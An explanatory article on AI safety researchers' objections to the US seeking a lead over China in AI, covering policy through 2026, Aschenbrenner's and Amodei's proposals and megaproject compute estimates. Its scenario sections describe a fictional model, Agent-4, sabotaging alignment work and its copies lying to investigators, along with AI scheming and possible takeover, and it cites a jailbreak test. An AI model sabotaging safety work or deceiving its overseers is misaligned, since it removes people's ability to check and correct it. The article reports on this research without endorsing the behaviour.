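# Objections from AI safety researchers to seeking a national lead in AI

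## The call for an American lead and the researchers who object

Lead-seeking is a policy of getting or keeping one country, or a group of allies, ahead of its rivals in advanced artificial intelligence. In American discussions, the rival is nearly always China. Politicians and companies want the lead for reasons such as exports and military strength. Some people who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe want it because they think a country well ahead of its rivals could slow down when the danger is greatest and make its systems safe without being overtaken. Other researchers share that fear but think that seeking a lead would make a catastrophe more likely.

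Both camps are thinking mainly of systems that do not exist yet. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people in nearly all such work. Timelines are estimates of how long it will be until either exists, so a researcher with "short timelines" expects AGI within a few years. The catastrophe safety researchers discuss most is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions.

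The value of a lead depends on lead time, which is how long a rival would take to match the leader's capability. A country six months ahead could in principle use most of that time for testing and still be first. It can gain lead time by speeding itself up, or by slowing its rival through denial measures such as chip export controls and protection against theft. Several of the disagreements among safety researchers arise because a person can favour one of these approaches and oppose the other.

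### How the call for a lead entered policy

American officials talked of an AI race with China well before many of them talked of AGI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a history of the idea by one of its critics, traces the alarm to 2017, when China's State Council announced its aim to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, led by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, called for the Pentagon to increase its AI spending fivefold and for tighter export controls on chip-making equipment. The Biden administration imposed broad export controls on advanced chips in October 2022. ChatGPT came out the next month. After that, according to Transformer, key officials grew concerned that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance.

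Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave this idea its best-known form in June 2024, in a long essay called "Situational Awareness". In the chapter *The Project*, he predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Its target would be AGI, with superintelligence soon after. He expected the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He thought outright nationalisation was possible but unnecessary, since the laboratories might work with the Defense Department much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does. Aschenbrenner called his main claim descriptive rather than normative, but he also seems to advocate the project. In the same chapter he calls it "the only sane one" of the available options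 and says he wants it to win a clear lead over authoritarian powers, partly to leave room for work on safety.

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a related proposal in his essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He called it an "entente strategy" and credited the idea to a draft from the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. As Transformer summarises it, a group of allied democracies would scale up AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to key chips. They would then offer other countries a share of the economic benefits in return for joining the democratic side, and those that refused would face a superior military. Amodei proposed a coalition rather than the single national project Aschenbrenner foresaw. He prefers the phrase "powerful AI" to AGI but means much the same systems.

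The call reached an official body the following month, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that Congress created to advise it on China, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" its top recommendation for 2024. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, quote the commission's stated purpose for the program as "racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence capability". The commission also wanted Congress to give the executive branch the authority and funding to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. But the commission only advises, and Congress was free not to act on the recommendation.

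The commission proposed an AGI megaproject, meaning a state-led effort to build AGI with spending on the scale of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. Berg and Ho, who work with the research institute Epoch AI, estimate that the Manhattan Project took 0.4% of US output in its peak year and Apollo about 0.8%, equivalent to roughly $122 billion and $244 billion a year in the 2025 economy.

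The Trump administration kept the language of a race but changed the goal. On 23 July 2025 it released "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan", which the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) treats as the president's AI strategy. The plan opens by claiming that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. It calls for removing regulatory barriers, building data centres faster, discouraging state AI laws and having the government, above all the Defense Department, buy more AI. Trump issued three executive orders alongside it. According to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025), they dealt with ideological neutrality in the models that agencies buy, faster approval of data centres, and exports of complete American AI systems.

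None of this required AGI. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, described winning as the world running on American technology rather than China's. His colleague Sriram Krishnan, whom Transformer also quotes, called the expectation that AGI would arrive soon a harmful distraction and said events had all but refuted it. The plan still affected at least one person who thinks about safety. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when it came out. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant complained that the plan's first line made it very hard to argue for safety guardrails in China.

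The Genesis Mission followed in November 2025, when Trump signed an executive order that likened the new programme to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The order directs the Department of Energy, which runs the programme, to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers with the government's scientific datasets, so that researchers can train models for science and use AI agents to test hypotheses and automate parts of their work. The priority fields include biotechnology, nuclear energy, critical materials and semiconductors. Like the programme the commission recommended, the Genesis Mission is sponsored by the government and has been compared to the Manhattan Project, but its stated goal is to speed up science with AI, not to develop AGI.

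### Where US policy stands in December 2026

The United States has no publicly known AGI megaproject. Competing private companies build the most capable systems. The government asks them for safeguards, coordinates its own agencies, restricts China's access to chips and talks to Beijing.

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the White House announced in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). According to Gulf News' *Trump unveils 'Super Intelligence Force' as US races ahead in AI*, the order temporarily applies the existing legal definition of AI to the new term and gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose another definition to Congress. An American official who speaks of leading the world in super intelligence therefore means AI in general, including ordinary chatbots. Researchers still use "superintelligence"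 for systems far beyond human ability, so a government pledge to lead in super intelligence is not evidence of a plan to build such systems.

On the day of the order, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to put internal controls on their models during training and deployment, and to have internal teams check that the controls work. They also agreed to bring in outside auditors and set up board committees to review the findings. Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats among the risks the controls should cover. The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and the signatories acknowledged that writing the steps into law over time might make sense (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump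 says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Amodei, who signed, said the same day that the way to address the risks was "still under discussion".

Trump had already issued an order in June on official review of frontier models, the most capable ones, before their public release. A draft had proposed a 90-day review window. He delayed signing after companies and investors objected, and the signed order allows 30 days, according to PPC Land (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic welcomed the order as a step towards strengthening American leadership in AI, which suggests how easily safety measures, too, are now described in terms of the American lead.

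In early October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. All four report to the president and his chief of staff, and their task is to coordinate the federal effort so that America "continues to lead the World". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the Force's contacts as consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. Trump did not ask the Force to build an AI system, so it differs greatly from The Project that Aschenbrenner imagined. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force, which Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence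 Task Force* (2026) describes as a unit to protect American AI from foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. Intelligence and law-enforcement officials therefore have a larger role in AI policy than they had a year ago.

The administration is both talking and competing with China. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. Their statements, compared in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), nearly match, except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese State Council wrote "AI". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said the aims were to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and warn each other of serious incidents, according to Mint's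 *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed, according to Bessent, that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) repeats a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure, more broadly, that AI "remains under human control". Neither account mentions a limit on how capable a system either country may build. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported Bessent as saying that the agreement had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened its export controls to stop Chinese firms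 from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries.

Trump has refused to slow development down. He said in late September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", and on the day of the accord he said it should not "stifle" the technology. At the end of November he was still campaigning for the new name. The bigger change of the autumn may be in Congress, where Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* notes. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to Common Dreams, it would prohibit developing superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a Cabinet-level agency. Sanders now wants the new majority to act, but such a bill would still need the president's signature or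 enough votes to override a veto.

### Who objects, and to what

AI safety researchers are divided over whether to seek an American lead in AI. Some of the most influential advocates of seeking one came from the AI safety field. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because its pace of progress alarmed them, and Jason Matheny, one of several people whose work led to the 2022 export controls, had earlier researched existential risk at Oxford.

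The critics include Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, who calls the story of a US-China race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis and Gideon Futerman of the Center for AI Safety argue that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, rejected Amodei's entente strategy soon after it appeared. In Beijing, Kwan Yee Ng of the safety consultancy Concordia AI says that the race framing crowds out more useful policy. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, wants companies to stop training new frontier models immediately and the government to negotiate a deal with China that makes the halt international.

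People also change their positions. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". By the end of 2026 he was Meta's chief AI officer and was publicly warning that humanity might lose control of a superintelligence, though Fithian complained that Wang offered no plan to stop or slow down. Amodei has become one of the most outspoken advocates of a slowdown.

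The critics make three main objections. First, efforts to stay ahead speed up the whole field, so dangerous AI arrives before anyone knows how to control it. Second, fear of losing leads developers and governments to shorten tests or accept risks they would otherwise refuse. Third, once officials treat AI as a matter of national security, secrecy and military priorities can cut safety researchers off from the systems they need to study and from colleagues abroad.

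## How a lead is supposed to pay for safety

"The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness, is the fullest statement of the case that critics attack. Its first argument is about war rather than safety. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to give whoever has it a decisive military advantage, large enough to defeat any rival, including one with nuclear weapons.

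Aschenbrenner compares a lead in superintelligence with the coalition's technological lead in the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to prepare its defenses, but a coalition with technology perhaps 20 to 30 years ahead beat it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner argues that billions of automated scientists could make a century of military progress in less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive as the coalition's. He thinks even a nuclear deterrent would fail against it, because better sensors would find submarines, tiny drones would sabotage missiles, and robot factories would make thousands of interceptors for each missile that got through. He admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much practical frictions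 would slow this progress. But he thinks a lead of a few months might be enough if there is a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI systems quickly build better AI systems.

This is also why Aschenbrenner dismisses an early treaty. A government that takes AI seriously enough to fear it will also see what it could gain by developing it first, so both sides would have a strong motive to cheat. He contrasts this with the arms control of the 1980s, which left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so neither could have gained much from a secret crash programme. He thinks AI would be more like a world with no warheads at all, or with fast-changing technology, where a small violation could overturn the balance. "Breakout", a dash to superintelligence in breach of the treaty, would be too easy and too tempting.

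How easily a country could break a treaty and dash ahead depends partly on how much computing power it could hide. In *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) consider a pact under which both countries switch off their AI chips and let inspectors check. They estimate that a hidden cluster with 5% of the earlier computing power could do research only about 5% as fast. A cheating country would therefore gain ground slowly, though the one that hid more chips would still get ahead in the long run. Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, also reject the claim that a slowdown with China is unworkable. So Aschenbrenner's case against treaties assumes both that a few months would be decisive and that nobody would notice the dash in time to respond.

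If no treaty can hold, how careful the rivals can be depends on the size of the gap between them. Aschenbrenner writes that with a lead of only two months, the United States would have "no margin at all for safety" and would race through its own intelligence explosion for fear of China's. With a two-year lead, it could give up part of that lead to make its systems safer. His example is a six-month delay in the middle of the intelligence explosion to get more assurance that the systems are safe. Alternatively, the leader could move a large fraction of its computing power from making AI more capable to alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

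If the rival keeps to its old pace, a leader who is two years ahead can delay for six months and still be eighteen months ahead, but one who is only two months ahead would end up four months behind.

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to offer China an agreement once it is clear that the United States will win. The United States would promise non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits, and China would accept safety norms and limits on the spread of superintelligence in return. He thinks China would agree because it would know it could not win. His model is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, which he says the United States built by offering help with civilian nuclear power and backing the rules with its military strength.

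### Why Aschenbrenner wants a government project

A national lead is of little use to a company with a domestic rival close behind it. Suppose the United States is two years ahead of China, but the best American company is only three months ahead of the next. If the best company pauses for six months, it falls behind an American competitor, and the country hardly slows down.

In the chapter on The Project in Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that Western companies would have to coordinate to use their lead to slow down for safety. He expects competition to push them through the intelligence explosion instead, with at least some willing to abandon safety. A merged project under government command could stop with a single decision. He doubts that ordinary regulation could achieve this, because the decisions would come too fast and rest on ambiguous evidence. He imagines officials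 considering a three-month delay to the next training run just as they receive intelligence reports that China has stolen the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He thinks that probably no private company could protect those weights from a determined state, and that this alone is nearly enough reason to favour a government project.

Aschenbrenner is less sure that the government would handle superintelligence well. He recalls that the physicist Enrico Fermi at first got only $6,000 from the American uranium committee, and that Fermi's colleague Leo Szilard thought official slowness had delayed the atomic bomb by at least a year. Aschenbrenner claims only that leaving superintelligence to start-ups would be worse.

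Events in 2026 gave some support to Aschenbrenner's view of the companies. Choussat and Khoja report that on 28 July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Experts told Fortune (2026) that no single company could credibly slow down alone, because it would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. The companies therefore wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that would hold them all to the same rules at the same time. Aschenbrenner also sees the difficulty of slowing down alone, but common rules could coordinate a delay without the merger he proposes.

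A merger would also not end the race with China. Alex Zhao, an OpenAI research scientist who signed the July petition, compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could drive governments to tolerate catastrophic risks, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

### The entente and Anthropic's estimate of the lead

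Amodei's entente strategy would give the lead to a coalition of democracies, which would secure its own AI supply chain, scale up quickly, and restrict its rivals' access to chips. Tegmark writes in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that some people privately call the same idea "hegemony" or "crush China". Critics doubt that scaling quickly adds any usable time.

The plan aims to influence other governments by threatening them with a superior military and offering them a share of the benefits. Neither measure requires anyone to hold back an AI system while researchers test it. To use its lead for safety in the way Aschenbrenner describes, the entente would also need something like his six-month delay.

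Amodei has since called for a slowdown, but in May 2026 his company, Anthropic, was still arguing for a lead. Its policy paper *2028* (2026) describes two possible futures. In one, the United States and its allies act now and "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months, so China doesn't reach the American capabilities of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the other, Chinese models are a few months behind in 2028, and China may be putting them to use faster.

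Anthropic argues that a close race would make caution less likely on both sides. Companies would feel more pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Its evidence is mostly about how Chinese companies behave now. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tried a well-known jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, on several models. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek then went along with 94% of plainly harmful requests, while the American models used for comparison went along with 8%. These figures are a reason to prefer that American companies lead, but they don't show that a narrow gap makes anyone less cautious, which the safety argument depends on.

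The paper recommends three policies:

- closing loopholes in export controls, including chip smuggling, Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres, and sales of chip-making equipment;
- restricting access to American models and deterring "distillation attacks", in which Chinese companies use thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect a model's outputs and copy its abilities;
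- promoting exports of American AI.

Tighter chip controls and action against distillation are meant to hold competitors back, so they could lengthen the lead without American companies going any faster. When the paper came out, American controls did not cover the foreign data centres, and a bill to close that gap had passed the House but not the Senate. Promoting exports has more to do with market share. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in these policies, since it competes with the companies it wants the government to restrict.

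Anthropic does not explain how anyone would use the 12-to-24-month lead to work on safety. It says democracies could use the "breathing room" to set rules and norms, and it expects talks with China on safety to go best when the American advantage is large. In its favourable scenario, the American companies keep releasing much more capable models throughout.

### What the months would buy

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the leading company does use its lead for safety. By autumn 2027, OpenBrain, a fictional American company, is two months ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Its best model, Agent-4, does most of the research, and the company's safety staff find signs that the model is sabotaging their work on alignment. A whistleblower tells the press, and after a public outcry, a committee of company managers and government officials votes 6–4 to slow down.

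Staff spend most of these months investigating Agent-4. They lock the shared memory through which its half a million copies coordinate, so the copies have to write to each other in English. Several dozen outside researchers join the project, quintupling its expertise in alignment. The team asks isolated copies the same questions, catches them in contradictory lies, and gathers enough evidence to shut the model down. It then trains a replacement, Safer-1, which reasons in readable English so that people can notice if it plots against them. But Safer-1 speeds up AI research barely 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and by December the two countries are level.

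OpenBrain regains the lead because the US government steps in. The president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives him emergency powers over industry, to shut down the AGI projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. Its share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%. By February 2028 American cyberattacks are also slowing Chinese progress by 40%. So the two-month lead makes up for the slowdown only because the country has computing power in reserve at companies other than OpenBrain. A country that had already merged its companies, as Aschenbrenner wants, would have none.

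Kokotajlo and colleagues chose the scenario's events by asking what would most likely keep humans in control from that starting point, so the scenario isn't evidence that a slowdown of this kind would work. They prefer slowing down to racing, but they do not recommend the ending as a plan. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the proposal includes spreading power across more companies and countries, which is nearly the opposite of the merger in the story.

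*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a plan, which its drafters call very rough, for a responsible company with a lead of between 1 and 12 months. By default the company would keep scaling until its models could automate both AI research and safety research. It would then pause, using up most of its lead. The models would do much of the safety work, so a month of pause should achieve more when they are stronger. But before pausing, the company must pass through a stage at which its models may already be dangerous.

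During the pause, researchers would try to make sure that the models were not scheming (secretly pursuing their own aims) and would train them to do better safety work. The company would then hand the management of further AI development to the models. It would reserve part of its lead to give them time to build safe successors. It could also use its models to gain more time, for example by having them design ways to verify an international agreement, or weapons that could hold back a rival.

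The drafters write that the most likely outcome of their plan is arguably a takeover by misaligned AI, because a lead of at most 12 months doesn't allow enough safety work. Anthropic hopes for a lead of at least 12 months. How much each extra month would improve the odds is a matter of judgement, and Aschenbrenner gives no calculation for his figure of two years.

### What has to be true of the lead

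For the argument to work, the lead must be real, the leader must know about it, thieves must not be able to erase it, and somebody must spend it on safety. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* makes the general point that a plan that needs all of its conditions to hold is much less likely to succeed than any one of them is to hold. If four independent conditions each had an 80% chance of being met, all four would be met only about 41% of the time. The four conditions here are not independent, and nobody knows their true probabilities, but the odds of meeting them all still fall quickly with each added condition.

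The present lead seems closer to Aschenbrenner's two months than to his two years. In May 2026 Anthropic cited estimates of "at least several months" and called them uncertain. Stanford University's AI Index found the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March, according to Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026). A gap in scores does not translate directly into months, however. The American advantage in chips is far larger. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce just 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. It says Chinese models have stayed close because of smuggling, foreign data centres and distillation.

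A country that is two years ahead but believes the gap is two months will probably behave as if it were two months. The gap may also get harder to estimate, because Chinese companies seem to be keeping more of their best models private, according to Anthropic. Aschenbrenner's deal also requires China to know it is losing. That could itself be dangerous, since he expects in Situational Awareness that there will be a big incentive to disable a rival's data centres before its advantage becomes permanent.

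Theft could remove most of a lead at once. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that weak security made it trivial for China to infiltrate American laboratories, and he treated this as a reason to tighten their security. The AI2040 roadmap argues that if Chinese progress comes mostly from leaked American models and algorithms, an early American slowdown would give up almost none of the lead, because it would slow China too.

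Having a lead does not oblige anyone to use it for caution. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* offers a playbook for a cautious developer, but it is not meant to be enforceable. The paper expects companies in practice to scale too quickly, past the points where they should stop. Even in the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, the president turns down a deal with China and uses the recovered lead to try to defeat it outright. When some researchers beg for more time to check Safer-4, the first superintelligence, OpenBrain continues because DeepCent is close behind.

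## How much a state-funded project could speed up AI

An AGI megaproject would add to a country's lead only if it built AI faster than private companies would have. Aschenbrenner hopes for this speedup, which his critics fear. Berg and Ho concluded in July 2025 that a national project could bring forward the growth of AI training runs by about two years. Theirs still appears to be the most detailed public estimate of the speedup.

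Berg and Ho ask how large a training run the United States could carry out if the government pooled the companies' AI resources and spent money at the rate of the Manhattan Project or Apollo. They do not recommend such a project or predict that one will happen. They assume the money and political support would be available and look mainly at chips and electricity.

Their estimate is about training compute, the total arithmetic used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Researchers write 2e29 for a 2 followed by 29 zeros. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, but other factors also improve models.

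### From Apollo's budget to a training run

Berg and Ho suppose that the government spends at the Apollo program's peak rate, about $244 billion a year, for three years and then uses every chip it has bought for one 100-day training run.

| Step | Factor | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | | $244 billion |
| Three years of purchases, as chips improve 30% a year in value for money | × 3.99 | $974 billion |
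| Share of the budget spent on hardware | × 0.8 | $779 billion |
| Computing speed per dollar in 2025 | × 2.2e10 FLOP per second | 1.7e22 FLOP per second |
| Length of the run, 100 days | × 8.64 million seconds | 1.5e29 FLOP |
| Share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice | × 0.4 | 5.9e28 FLOP |
| Use of 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers | × 2 | 1.2e29 FLOP |

The factor of 3.99 is the sum of 1, 1.3 and 1.69. Compared with the first year, a dollar buys 30% more computing in the second and 69% more in the third. The last step doubles the result because chips calculate about twice as fast with shorter, less precise numbers. The final figure is about 300 times the training compute of xAI's Grok 3. Berg and Ho estimate that Grok 3 took 4e26 FLOP to train, the most of any model at the time.

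Berg and Ho also make a second estimate, which assumes no government money. If Nvidia's sales kept growing as they did in 2025, spending on AI hardware in the United States would reach about $230 billion a year anyway. They calculate that a project that pooled all of this hardware would have the computing power of about 27 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit, and could perform about 3e29 FLOP in 100 days.

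That figure is hard to reproduce. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the H100's peak speed as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 27 million H100s would perform about 1.8e29 operations in 100 days. This is close to Berg and Ho's headline figure of a 2e29 FLOP training run by the end of 2027, which would use 500 times as much compute as Grok 3.

If companies were going to buy about as many chips anyway, most of the estimated acceleration would come from putting the chips under one organisation and running a single very large job on them, and the budget would matter much less.

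A project that has to buy its own chips can no longer meet the headline date of the end of 2027, because that required three years of purchases starting in 2025, and the government didn't begin then. If it starts in January 2027 with the same yearly budget, three years of spending would pay for about 2e29 FLOP, since chips will be better value by then, but the run would finish in early 2030. If the largest private run keeps growing fourfold a year from Grok 3, a company will reach that scale in the second half of 2029. A project on Apollo's budget would then reach it after the private sector, unless it also took over the companies' chips.

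### Whether the country could power it

Berg and Ho estimate that their 27 million H100 equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts (GW) of power, more than New York City's average draw of 5.7 GW. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the leading AI supercomputer would need 9 GW in 2030 if existing trends continue.

Berg and Ho think the government could find the electricity. Companies already planned 8.8 GW of new gas-fired capacity for 2027, and enough of it to power the project might cost about $8 billion, much less than the chips. The government could also expand one of the large data-centre sites under way in Abilene, Texas, or Homer City, Pennsylvania, and requisition power from nearby plants. Raising either site to 7.4 GW would take about 2% of Texas's generating capacity or 6% of Pennsylvania's. Gas plants of more than 3 GW have usually taken about five years to build, but Berg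 and Ho cite a huge Egyptian power programme as proof that a determined government can build much faster.

Epoch AI's newer data make 7.4 GW look low. That total allows about 274 watts per H100 equivalent. In its documentation, Epoch AI assumes that a GB200, an Nvidia chip that companies were installing in 2025, needs about 2,090 watts and does the work of 2.53 H100s, which is about 826 watts per H100 equivalent. A cluster of 27 million H100 equivalents built from GB200s would therefore need about 22 GW. Part of the gap may come from Berg and Ho's assumption of 40% utilisation, since a chip doing 40% of its peak arithmetic usually draws well over 40% of its peak power. The chips on sale in 2027 will be more efficient than the GB200, but they would have to be three times as efficient for the cluster to need only 7.4 GW.

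A shortfall of this size wouldn't rule the project out. Berg and Ho deliberately tested the hardest case, with all the chips in one place, and a project could instead spread a training run over several sites. But electricity would still limit the project sooner than they expected.

### How many years the extra compute is worth

Saying that a run comes two years early requires knowing when it would otherwise have come. That date depends on how fast training compute is growing, and small differences in the growth rate add up over several years. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that training compute for the most notable models had grown 4.1 times a year since 2010. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* gave a range of four to five times a year, though there was little data on the private companies' best models after early 2025.

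Training compute would take about 4.5 years to rise 500-fold from Grok 3's level in early 2025 if it grew fourfold a year, and about 3.9 years if it grew fivefold. Without a state-funded project, a training run of 2e29 FLOP would come in the second half of 2029 at the slower rate, or around the end of 2028 at the faster one. The table shows how many years a project would gain by reaching each of Berg and Ho's three figures by the end of 2027.

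| Size of the run | Years gained if compute grows 4× a year | Years gained if compute grows 5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2e29 FLOP | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 2e29 FLOP | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3e29 FLOP | 1.9 | 1.2 |

Only the largest run, measured against the slower trend, gives a speedup of close to two years. Berg and Ho seem to have used this combination, because they compare their result with an earlier Epoch report on whether fourfold growth could continue up to 3e29 FLOP by the end of the decade. Their headline run of 2e29 FLOP gives a speedup of 1.0 to 1.6 years.

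Two years of compute growth also produces less than two years of AI progress, because some progress comes from researchers finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. A project that buys more chips doesn't automatically get next year's ideas. Suppose, for example, that training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Together they improve models as much as a 12-fold yearly rise in compute alone would. A 16-fold jump in chips, which is two years of growth at the old rate, then gives only about 1.1 years of overall progress. On the same assumption about algorithms, the 1.0 to 1.6 years gained by the headline run shrink to about seven to eleven months.

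The threefold figure is an assumption. At twofold, the 16-fold jump would be worth 1.3 years, and at fivefold about eleven months. The calculation also assumes that algorithms improve at the same rate however much compute a project has, but researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need chips. A project with several times the compute of any company could run more experiments, so its algorithms might improve faster, which would make the gain larger than the illustration suggests. But it couldn't run these extra experiments while the 100-day run was using all its chips.

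### Private companies now outspend Apollo

Three years of spending at Apollo's peak rate would total $732 billion. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend about as much in 2026 alone. Their October forecasts for capital spending that year add up to between $720 billion and $740 billion (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). In the third quarter they spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier.

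Some of this private spending pays for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and some of it goes to data centres abroad. Even counting only AI chips and data centres, Epoch AI expected worldwide spending to approach a yearly rate of $1 trillion in 2026, equal to about 3% of US output. Apollo spending peaked at 0.8% of US output. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) similarly reports that commitments over about five years exceed the entire inflation-adjusted cost of either Apollo or the Manhattan Project.

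Private companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, which was not true of atomic bombs before the Manhattan Project, so a government megaproject could no longer put in far more money than anyone else would. Spending $244 billion a year would add about a third to the four companies' combined budget.

One company may soon have as much computing power as Berg and Ho allotted to the whole national project in their July 2025 estimate. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, and that number had roughly quadrupled in each of the two years before. Two more years of that growth would bring it to about 28 million by the end of 2027. OpenAI's plans for electrical capacity point to slightly slower growth. It also needs many of its chips to serve customers, so it probably won't devote them all to one training run.

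The companies may not be able to keep spending at this rate. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that the four lost $900 billion in market value after their October results, and that they now spend more than their own earnings can cover. Amazon, Google and Meta together had $36.4 billion left over after investment in the third quarter of 2025, but were $45.2 billion short a year later, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times. Bank of America still expects spending to grow, and estimates that the largest data-centre companies could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than they bring in, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

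Government money would therefore matter most if investors became unwilling to keep funding AI's growth. A project would then keep the existing trend going, speeding up AI only relative to the slowdown that would otherwise have happened. Sustaining the trend would be expensive. The leading laboratories have been growing faster than the industry partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips, and Epoch AI calculates that once they can no longer increase their share, fourfold growth would require total spending to more than double every year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would have to exceed $2 trillion in 2028 and $4 trillion, or roughly 12% of US output, in 2029.

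Aschenbrenner expects Congress to appropriate trillions. In *Situational Awareness* (*IV. The Project*), he cites the precedent of spring 2020, when Congress approved emergency spending of more than 10% of GDP within weeks of the pandemic's arrival. But Congress did not have to repeat that spending every year, let alone double it.

### What the government could still add

If money adds little, a state-funded project would speed up AI mainly by merging existing projects. Berg and Ho estimate that putting all the computing power under one organisation would give the largest project four to five times as much as it would otherwise have. This is about one year of growth, and it requires neither new chips nor a faster supply of electricity.

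Epoch AI's later figures give a slightly smaller gain. At the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100 equivalents, Anthropic perhaps 1.2 million, xAI about 650,000, and the frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta about 2.4 million between them. Together they had around 6 million, or 3.4 times OpenAI's share. If compute grows fourfold a year, a 3.4-fold jump equals just under eleven months of compute growth. Assuming again that algorithms improve threefold a year, it equals about six months of overall progress.

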